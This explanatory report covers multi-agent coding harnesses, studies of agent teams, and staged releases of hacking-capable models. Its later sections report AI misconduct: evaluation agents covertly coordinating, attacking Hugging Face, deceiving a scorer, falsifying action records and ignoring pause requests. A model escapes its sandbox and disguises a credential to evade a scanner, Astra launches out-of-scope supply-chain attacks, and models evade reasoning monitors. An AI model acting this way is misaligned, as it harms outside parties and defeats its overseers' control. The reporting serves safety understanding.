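Agent teams now differ less from other groups of agents, because named subagents and a user's separate sessions can also exchange messages. Teams are now distinguished mainly by their shared task list and fixed lead. The experimental label and off-by-default setting apply to only this one of Claude Code's several multi-agent designs, and some of the others are on by default.

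On 16 October, Anthropic turned on fork subagents by default in scripted sessions, the desktop app and VS Code as well. Since 22 October, when Claude Code helps developers build subagent teams for Managed Agents, another Anthropic product, those teams use dynamic workflows by default instead of a coordinator. Since 3 November, messages have reached background agents sooner because the command an agent is running moves to the background when a message comes in.

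On 9 November, Anthropic raised a limit on messages between sessions from 10 to 20. Once a session in the Code tab of the desktop app reaches the limit, it can't message the user's other sessions again until the user types something. The limit is a simple form of supervision, since it restricts how long a session can keep messaging others with no person involved. Anthropic gave no reason for raising it.

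Some of the autumn changes gave users more control over agents or more visibility into what they were doing. In October, Anthropic let add-ons called mods refuse individual agents in a workflow. On 3 November, it added a notice that appears when auto mode's check of a subagent's action returns no answer. Previously, the main view didn't show when this happened.

### The dispute over Claude Flow

Two days after kieranklaassen's January analysis, the developer of Claude Flow, a community project for coordinating groups of Claude agents, commented under it as ruvnet that Anthropic "keeps ripping off Claude Flow". He linked to a comparison between TeammateTool and the third version of his project, put the overlap at 92%, and called the concepts, data structures and workflows nearly identical.

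He broke the figure down into 95% for core concepts, 93% for workflow patterns, 90% for data structures and 70% for terminology. Their plain average is 87%, and his comment gives no weighting that would produce 92%. More importantly, the percentages are one interested party's judgement of how alike two designs are, not a measure of shared code.

Other commenters disagreed about what the similarity meant. delorenj thought ruvnet had reached the correct solution first, but that others would have reached it anyway because the design was obvious. dgtise25 replied that Anthropic should still have credited a pioneer. robert-hoffmann agreed about credit and pointed out that Anthropic still had time to give it, as the feature wasn't out yet. He added that Claude Flow has an MIT licence, which lets others reuse the code. After reading ruvnet's full comparison, he concluded that the underlying technology,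 such as the database and memory, seemed totally different, and that Claude Flow was "an inspiration at best". kieranklaassen thought the function drew on many sources, including Beads, a task tracker for coding agents.

Anthropic didn't reply in the thread, and its February announcement of agent teams credited no outside project. The company may have designed the feature independently, since a leader, workers, a task list and mailboxes are common ways to coordinate agents. Osmani named two other tools, Conductor and Gas Town, that developers were already using for this. Claude Flow may instead have influenced the design. It was public and known to many Claude Code users before TeammateTool was discovered, so Anthropic's developers could well have seen it.

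Neither argument settles whether Anthropic copied anything. ruvnet compared his project with a list of names and messages from a scrambled program, which can reveal similar ideas but not copied code. The source code that Anthropic exposed by mistake in March would allow a much better test, since anyone who has it could compare it directly with ruvnet's code.

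## What multi-agent coordination adds to a model's abilities and risks

Turning on a team function doesn't change the model's weights, so any improvement must come from the harness. The agents may do better because they divide the work and check each other. But they also make more attempts than a single agent and usually use more computing power, and a user can get both without a team function.

### More attempts without a team

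Suppose a model solves a certain kind of task with probability p, and n copies of it try the task with no contact between them. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a success probability of p = 0.3 per attempt and n = 5 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 0.83, even though the model itself is no more capable.

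The user benefits from the extra attempts only if someone can recognise the right answer. Tests may do this for a program, but a research question often has no such test. Someone who picks one of the five answers at random has a 0.3 chance of being right, the same as with a single attempt. A majority vote can do even worse. If all the failed attempts give the same wrong answer, the vote is right only when at least three of the five attempts succeed, which happens about 16% of the time.

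The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, but copies of one model tend to fail on the same tasks. If a model solves half of a set of tasks with probability 0.6 and can't solve the other half, its average success rate is still 0.3, but five attempts raise it to only about 0.49.

### What a team adds and what it costs

A team of agents can work on different parts of a job at the same time. It also has more total context, because each agent can fill its own context window with different material. One agent can check another's work, which may catch mistakes that the agent who made them would have repeated.

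Agents that work together have to use tokens to tell each other what they have found. These messages are summaries, so details get lost, whereas a single agent has the whole history in its context window until the window is full. Agents may also duplicate or undo each other's work, and an agent that accepts a wrong result from another will build on it.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested how these effects balance out. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. The instructions, tools and computing budget stayed the same, so an agent in a team got fewer steps than an agent working alone. They compared a single agent with four designs:

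- **Isolated agents** work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- **A lead with workers** divides the job, checks the results and combines them.
- **Peers** have no lead and debate the answer in rounds.
- **A mixed team** has a lead, but its workers can also message each other. This is the closest to Claude Code's agent teams.

The isolated agents show what parallel attempts achieve when nobody picks out the right answer. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's score, so +81% in the first row means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

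| Task | Success rate of one agent | Isolated agents | Lead with workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Averaged over all the benchmarks and team designs, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent. Teams of peers were the best design for web research (+9%) and office tasks (+6%). The mixed team did 73% better than a single agent on financial analysis but 39% worse on planning, where the other three team designs did even worse.

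Even in financial analysis, coordination explains only part of the gain. Isolated agents, which exchanged no messages, achieved about 70% of the improvement that the lead and workers did. Most of the gain came from covering more material in parallel, and the rest came from the lead's checking and combining.

The records of individual runs show why the results differ so much. In one financial task, a single agent searched the news, looked briefly at company filings and followed up one source after another. In the team version, different agents covered the news, the filings and the effects on operations, and a lead agent combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Only the crafting agent was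 necessary, and the messages between agents used up budget that they needed for planning.

Checking by other agents reduced some errors. Agents working alone left out relevant earlier information in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for teams with a lead. The study's figure of 17.2-fold error amplification for isolated agents is an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the share of tasks that fail. By that second measure, teams had 1.1 to 1.3 times the error rate of a single agent.

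Kim and colleagues also propose that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold matched 94% of 16 further cases. But the term in their statistical model that directly tests the idea did not hold up once they accounted for having only six benchmarks, so 45% is best treated as a rule of thumb. The web and command-line results also show that adding agents doesn't always help when a single agent scores low.

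The two software benchmarks are the closest to what Claude Code does, but they are the weakest part of the evidence. Each combination was tested on only 20 tasks, so the results are typically uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Because the budgets were equal, the results show only whether a fixed amount of computing is better used on one agent or several, while people who turn on agent teams normally use more.

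### When better memory does most of the work

The Chinese company Moonshot publishes scores for its model Kimi K2.5 both as a single agent and as an "agent swarm". The model decides when to create subagents and what to give them. According to Kimi's announcement, it can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls.

The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) states that the swarm raised the F1 score from 72.8% to 79.0% on WideSearch, a benchmark that requires collecting many items from the web, and cut the waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5. F1 combines the share of required items the system found with the share of its answers that were correct. A hundred agents working at once can finish sooner and still use more tokens, so the shorter wait doesn't show that the swarm is cheaper to run.

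The model card, also titled *Kimi K2.5*, has a more informative comparison on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. The model scored 60.6 in the basic setting, 74.9 with context management and 78.4 as a swarm. Context management means controlling what stays in the model's context window during a long search, for example by removing old results. A single agent with context management achieved 14.3 of the 17.8 points gained. If a vendor reported only the first and last scores, the swarm's benefit would look about five times as large as the 3.5 points it added over context management.

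The swarm also depends on training as well as the harness. Moonshot trained the model to direct helpers, and a model without that training might gain less from the same harness. Moonshot's results therefore apply to a model trained for teamwork, while Kim and colleagues relied on instructions to make existing models follow a structure.

### Token costs

In Kim and colleagues' study, a single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, where a turn is one exchange of reasoning and response. Isolated agents averaged 11.4 turns, peers 26.1, a lead with workers 27.7 and a mixed team 44.3. Their fitted curve predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, so the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents.

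The study's token figures are inconsistent, so its turn counts are safer to use. Kim and colleagues report that they matched total reasoning tokens, with an average of 4,800 per trial, but they also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for a single agent and 21.5 for a lead with workers. At 4,800 tokens per trial and an overall success rate of 46.6%, a single agent would have only about 0.1 successes per 1,000 tokens. So would a lead with workers, whose success rate was almost the same.

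Kim and colleagues also cite a widely known figure from Anthropic's 2025 report on its multi-agent research system, that agents consume 15 times more tokens, but they don't say what the agents are being compared with. A comparison with an ordinary chat would mean something very different from a comparison with a single agent doing the same research, so the figure can't show how many extra tokens switching on a team of agents would use.

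*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in building web applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but total token use kept rising as the team grew. Users pay for the total, so eight agents isn't necessarily the cheapest or best team size for a job.

Kim and colleagues conclude that, with a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four agents leave each agent too little for its own reasoning. But when they varied the team size for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, performance peaked at seven agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, gained little beyond five agents under a lead. Anthropic's advice to start with three to five teammates fits this range, though the best number varies with the model and the task.

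### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Short benchmark tasks leave little room for a team to be useful. Anthropic published a much larger experiment, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, on the day it released agent teams. Carlini, a researcher at the company, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates code in the C language into instructions a processor can run.

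He calls the approach "agent teams", but he didn't use the feature that Claude Code users got. His agents had no lead agent and couldn't message each other. Each worked in its own container, an isolated computing environment, and a short script started a new session whenever one ended. They shared a code repository, where an agent claimed a task by writing a small file. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the repository's rules forced one to choose another. The agents then merged their changes, often after resolving conflicts.

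Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000, or about $10 per session. They read about 14 tokens for each one they wrote, partly because they started every session with no memory of the last one and had to find out where the project stood.

The result was a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working version of Linux for three types of processor. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It also had large gaps. It had to use GCC, an established compiler, for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Even with all its optimisations turned off, GCC produced more efficient programs. Toward the end of the project, new features and fixes frequently broke things that had worked.

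Chris Lattner, who created the compiler project LLVM, reviewed the code. Willison reports that Lattner was generally impressed and compared it to a "competent textbook implementation" rather than an experimental research compiler.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He writes that the check on the agents' work has to be nearly perfect, or they will solve the wrong problem. The same condition applies to the formula for repeated attempts, since more work helps only when there is a way to tell good work from bad.

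The agents also needed work they could divide. While hundreds of independent tests were failing, each agent could take a different one. Compiling Linux was a single large task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, and adding agents no longer helped. Carlini, rather than the agents, found a way to divide this task. He had GCC compile most of the files and the new compiler a random selection of the rest. If the result failed, the fault was in that selection, so different agents could look for different bugs.

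Some agents had special roles, such as removing duplicate code, improving the compiler's speed or writing documentation. Such specialization is a plausible benefit of a team, but its size is unknown because Carlini reports no run in which one agent had the same budget and tests. He instead compares the result with that of an earlier model, Opus 4.5, which had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. The improvement shows progress in the model, but the contribution of having 16 agents remains unmeasured, apart from the obvious gain in speed.

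### Expressing a gain as training compute

Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the **compute-equivalent gain**. An enhancement's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it. For example, if a harness raises a model's score from 40 to 50, and a model trained with five times as much compute also scores 50 without the harness, the gain is 5.

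A 2023 survey covered published results for tools, prompting methods, scaffolding (software that structures a model's work), ways of selecting among several solutions, and training on generated data. Most of these enhancements improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Some required fine-tuning, which typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Because the figures date from 2023 and come from other researchers' experiments, they can't be applied to current agent teams.

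The unit works well when a harness change raises a score that also rises steadily with model size. Applying it to Kimi K2.5's swarm, for example, would require versions of the model trained with different amounts of compute, to find the one that scores 78.4 on BrowseComp without helpers. The result would also depend on the single-agent score used as the baseline, since starting from 60.6 would count the effect of context management as part of the swarm's gain.

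The unit makes little sense for other harness gains. No amount of training can give a model a document written after its training ended, or permission to run a program. A team that returns the same answer in a quarter of the time is useful, but the score doesn't measure speed. A single average would also hide how much a team's effect varies by task. The same design nearly doubled success in financial analysis but halved it in planning.

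A developer pays for training once and spreads the expense over all later use, while a user pays for the extra tokens a team of agents uses on every job. A compute-equivalent gain of 5 therefore doesn't mean that a team is the cheaper way to reach a given level of performance over a year of heavy use.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that a developer doesn't fully control what its finished model will be able to do, because many other people can enhance it. Carlini, for example, needed only a short script, containers and a shared repository to run 16 agents in parallel. When a vendor keeps its own team function switched off, ordinary users lose a convenient version of it, but a skilled user with access to the model can build another.

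### Coordination that nobody switched on

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart formed a large group. The company was testing several models' hacking abilities on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into test software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The agents had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives an outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research.

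Some of the agents found that they could leave messages for others on an internal service they needed for their work. OpenAI unknowingly removed one such message board at the start of July, when it rebuilt the service after an outage, but agents set up new ones on 8 July. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. About 700 of them joined an attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face and gained access to some of its servers and a limited amount of private data.

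Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, though neither they nor OpenAI knew this at the start. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the required strings by cheating, but they had read that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR found that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents' efforts did not improve their scores.

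According to METR, coordination let the agents reach milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked their own tasks in experiments to produce information for the others. One agent took on much of the organising and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work traceable to it. New agents could also pick up what earlier ones had discovered, so progress was no longer lost when a run ended.

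Bad decisions spread through the same channel. One agent stopped because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a deadline of six minutes, and the first took this as permission and continued. Claude Code's labelling of messages between agents is meant to prevent this failure. OpenAI's agents had no equivalent protection on the board, which OpenAI didn't know they were using.

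Some agents read the board, concluded that the activity was wrong and left. Others objected to particular tactics, such as emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. These agents didn't stop the attack, because enough others carried on. Agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 long transcripts to analyse, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which METR warns were often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had successfully falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that, except where noted, the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

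The incident is poor evidence of what a customer's agent team would do, because the model mainly responsible was unusually persistent and for internal use only, and the agents had been told to hack something. In a later test, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

The unauthorised communication between OpenAI's agents shows that agents can coordinate without a product feature for it. Carlini's agents had already worked together using only shared files, though by design. A vendor that removes its agents' messaging tool therefore hasn't isolated them if they can still write to a place that other agents read. However, OpenAI had trained some of its models to work in groups and believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of this training, so models without it might not behave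 the same way.

One OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled the outage in July didn't know how significant that was. OpenAI also had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these evaluations. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

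## Abilities held back inside a released model

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had weaker safeguards than the models OpenAI sells. Vendors can also use safeguards to release a single model in stages, blocking the riskiest uses for most customers and lifting some of the blocks for customers they have vetted. The main examples from 2026 concern hacking, because a model that finds software flaws can help people repair or exploit them.

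### Ways to withhold an ability

**Refusal training** teaches a model, during development, to decline certain requests. The model keeps the underlying ability, so people try to get around the refusals with specially written prompts, known as jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

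**Classifiers** are separate AI systems that check a model's inputs and outputs. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. Other systems scan certain conversations and block unsafe output, or look for suspicious patterns across several conversations.

**Restricting an agent's tools** limits what it can do with its knowledge. OpenAI's description of Astra's hacking ability includes the condition "with the right tools and access". A vendor can leave a tool out of its harness or switch it off, but this limit holds reliably only inside the vendor's own product, because developers using the API can often connect other tools.

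**Verified-user programmes** relax the filters for people whose identity and purpose the vendor has checked. OpenAI started one in December 2025 for certified security experts and organisations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates Codex model, adds trusted access program for cyber defense*.

A vendor can offer **separate versions** of a model to different customers. The versions may share the same weights and differ only in their classifiers, as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do. Or the vendor may train a special model, as OpenAI did when it built GPT-5.6-Cyber from GPT-5.6 Sol.

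A vendor can turn a classifier off for one customer without changing the model. Refusals are harder to adjust because they are trained into the weights. OpenAI partly solved this by training Astra to follow a stricter rule when the company has marked an account as higher risk, so the same model can refuse more requests from some users than from others.

### One request from two users

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*, the public version of Astra helps with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security but refuses to write working exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw. An employee who looks after a company's web server might ask for an exploit to prove to a manager that a flaw is serious, but a criminal could send the same request.

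For an ordinary user, the request meets these obstacles:

1. The model itself should refuse. If OpenAI has marked the account as higher risk, the model also refuses a wider range of related questions.
2. If the user disguises the request and the model begins to answer, a classifier can interrupt it.
3. If the model is working as an agent, another set of classifiers checks its reasoning and actions for anything unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues. In the API, the task simply stops.
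4. OpenAI can still detect the attempt afterwards by comparing conversations, and act against the account.

Approved users send requests through Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cyber defence, which the company divided into two tiers in August 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* describes Daybreak Blue as giving access to general models for defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking fixes. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specifically to find flaws and test exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the first new model in that tier, less often refuses risky tasks that have legitimate uses.

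Daybreak Blue access appears to cover more with Astra than it did in August. OpenAI labels a set of Astra's exploit-writing results as produced with that access, not in the model's default configuration. OpenAI still supervises approved users to some extent. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company monitors every external use of Astra that involves tools.

If an ordinary user sends Fable 5 a high-risk request, a classifier recognises the subject and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic tells the user when this happens. Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete these requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), so the user gets an answer without the stronger model's skill. Approved users of Mythos 5 get that skill directly.

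### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both products on 9 June 2026. It states that they are the same underlying model and charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for each. Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards* describes the safeguards as a configuration that Anthropic applies when the model runs, separate from the weights.

Fable 5's classifiers cover three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic planned three combinations:

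| Version | Hacking safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | On | On | Everyone |
| Mythos 5 for security work | Lifted | On | Cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing |
| Biology programme | On | Lifted | A small number of life-science researchers, some weeks later |

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's restricted programme for protecting important software. It began in April with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and everyone who had that model could move to Mythos 5. Anthropic describes the biology version in one passage as Fable 5 without the biology safeguards and in another as Mythos 5. Both descriptions fit, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights.

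Anthropic reports that more than 95% of Fable sessions involve no fallback, and that in those sessions the model performs as well as Mythos 5. The fallback rate varies widely between users because Anthropic set the biology filter to catch most requests in the field, so a biologist may trigger it constantly and an accountant never. The figure also doesn't separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, so readers can't tell from it how often the classifiers are wrong. Anthropic admits the classifiers are stricter than it would like and says it chose this to release the model sooner.

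In one set of Anthropic's hacking evaluations of the classifiers, Fable made no progress, but those tests included no attempts to evade the safeguards. A better test was a bug bounty in which outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all such jailbreaks and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time. It therefore keeps all traffic on these models, including from business customers, for 30 days.

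Anthropic staged the release because it expected high demand, as well as because of risk. It included Fable 5 in subscriptions only until 22 June and planned to charge for it separately after that until it had more computing capacity. At another point it suspended both models, which run on hosted servers, and later restored them.

In September, Anthropic released version 5.1 of both products, and the US government helped write the access programme for Mythos 5.1's biology capabilities. Anthropic has therefore kept the division by safeguards beyond the first pair of models. By November, OpenAI was comparing its own models with a model called Claude Fable 5.2.

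### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's decision to restrict Astra depended on its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real and critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human help.
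- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when a person gives it only a general goal.

The release took several steps in 2026:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
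| 1 September | Rated Astra as Critical and announced limits on its hacking functions |
| 3 September | Began the release with a limited group of organisations; paying ChatGPT users and API customers were to follow within days |
| 5 November | Introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, for Daybreak members |
| November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra, also rated Critical |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the slowdown before OpenAI had finished its tests. By 1 September, the company had further evidence that Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and an operating system and combined them into working attacks. Astra had also used two unknown flaws in a test that was supposed to involve only known ones. OpenAI concluded that the new safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

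Other users could have Astra within days, but its advanced hacking functions went first to a small group of testers. OpenAI said Daybreak Blue would follow, to support defensive use, but set no date for this step and named no test result that would trigger it. The stated condition for individual customers was membership of the programme, which requires approval. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards would at first interrupt more legitimate work than it wanted, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

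Two months later, Daybreak members could get *GPT‑6 Cyber* as well as the original Astra. OpenAI presents it as a model that finds exploitable flaws and develops repairs while staying within limits that the researcher sets. The public product also became stronger with GPT-6.2 Astra, but its resistance to jailbreaks fell in testing. Thezvi reports this in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, citing OpenAI's system card, the company's published report on the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI responded by adjusting the refusal rules for high-risk requests.

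### What AISI found with the safeguards off

On 28 September AISI published a test of Astra that it had run before the public release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, with its cyber classifiers off, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of simulated runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

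The models had a security task with a defined set of targets, and the software they attacked was outside that set. The percentages therefore measure how often a model went beyond its task and succeeded, not how often Astra would help a criminal who asked, or how often it could complete such an attack if it tried every time.

AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

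The result can't be used to estimate how often the public product would behave this way. Customers use Astra with classifiers and monitoring on, and AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block this behaviour. Most customers also give the model very different work. AISI considered the main limitation to be that signs of a simulation may have changed Astra's behaviour. It thought it possible that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation, but did not estimate how often.

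OpenAI's own tests had ranked the two models the other way round. The company gave them the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark involved in the Hugging Face attack, and added tempting targets that were off limits. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to reach these targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. (OpenAI gave 48% for Sol in its launch announcement.) One explanation is that Astra had learned to avoid the failure OpenAI was looking for, while AISI had built a different situation. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how its test related to the model's training. It also added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, which AISI's result illustrates.

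A second AISI test, reported on 1 December, measured ability more directly. Models had to gain administrative control of one part of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protection and no deliberately planted way in. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Successful runs with GPT-6.2 Astra had a median cost of $168.

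Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. AISI had disabled the safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a configuration error let the models start closer to their targets than intended. But better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the models' results. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version has stricter protection and requires extra vetting for wider access.

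Testers switch the classifiers off to find out what the model itself can do, as OpenAI explained in August about another AISI evaluation. This is the right way to determine how strong the safeguards need to be. Finding out whether they are strong enough requires a test in which people try to defeat them while they are on.

### Holding back a whole model

Vendors sometimes let only their own staff use a model. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused even internal use of one model, which it had designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture in geometry about two months earlier.

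The model's persistence caused the trouble. In one case, staff told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but it instead followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them to a public GitHub page. When its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, blocked outside access, the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and made the submission. Earlier models had given up at the same point. OpenAI soon withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it.

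In a second case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it, the model disguised a login credential and said openly that it did so to keep the scanner from recognising it. Each step could look harmless alone, so OpenAI concluded that it had to monitor whole sessions, not only single actions.

OpenAI stopped internal access and built new tests from the incidents. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. The model doesn't always make the same choices, so the replay was not an exact repeat.

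OpenAI restored limited access and, based on its own observation of its staff's use, reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face only a week before the post appeared, though during an evaluation. Fortune (2026) reports that the company did not know about the attack until a week after it occurred. OpenAI has since deactivated the unnamed internal model that had a key role in the attack, but has not made clear whether this was the long-horizon model.

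The second example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October but shelved in late September. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, states that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to concern that existing protections may not be enough for future models.

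A verified-user programme would not have solved this problem. It keeps a dangerous function away from people who might misuse it, but a model that exceeds its instructions is a risk even with a trustworthy user. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the smaller Sol model with GPT-6.1 Sol but Astra with the original GPT-6 Astra, which is consistent with GPT-6.1 Astra never having reached the public.

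### Does staged access give defenders time?

ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* reports OpenAI's argument that defenders have "a narrowing window to prepare" and should get the strongest models before attackers can use similar ones at scale. Finding a flaw helps a defender only if there is time to repair it. If an attacker gets the same model on the same day, both start looking at once, and the attacker needs to find only one unrepaired flaw.

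How much time this gives depends on how quickly other models catch up. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, did about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer range held for Astra, open models would reach its September level between January and April 2027. People can run open models without the classifiers that a hosted service would apply.

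Even a few months can help if defenders use the time. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Anthropic says that Glasswing has helped defenders secure critical software, and OpenAI was reporting the two unknown flaws from Astra's tests to the software's maintainers. Neither company's launch post includes a count of the flaws that partners repaired before attackers could use them, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

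Safeguards can also fail early. In December 2025 AISI reported that it had found a way past the protections of every system it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, which is real progress but still not much time for a determined attacker.

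Astra refused 91.5% of the test prompts, so 8.5% got past it. At that rate, ten independent jailbreaks would produce at least one success about 59% of the time. The real figure should be lower, because jailbreaks overlap and the classifiers and account checks add further protection, but a vendor still needs to detect repeated attempts as well as refuse individual ones.

Some of the monitoring is becoming less dependable too. OpenAI's monitors read the model's written reasoning, and the company found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. GPT-6.2 Astra was better still in some tests. These were stress tests, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. The results still weaken the argument that a risky model can be given to more people because a monitor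 will catch whatever the other safeguards miss.

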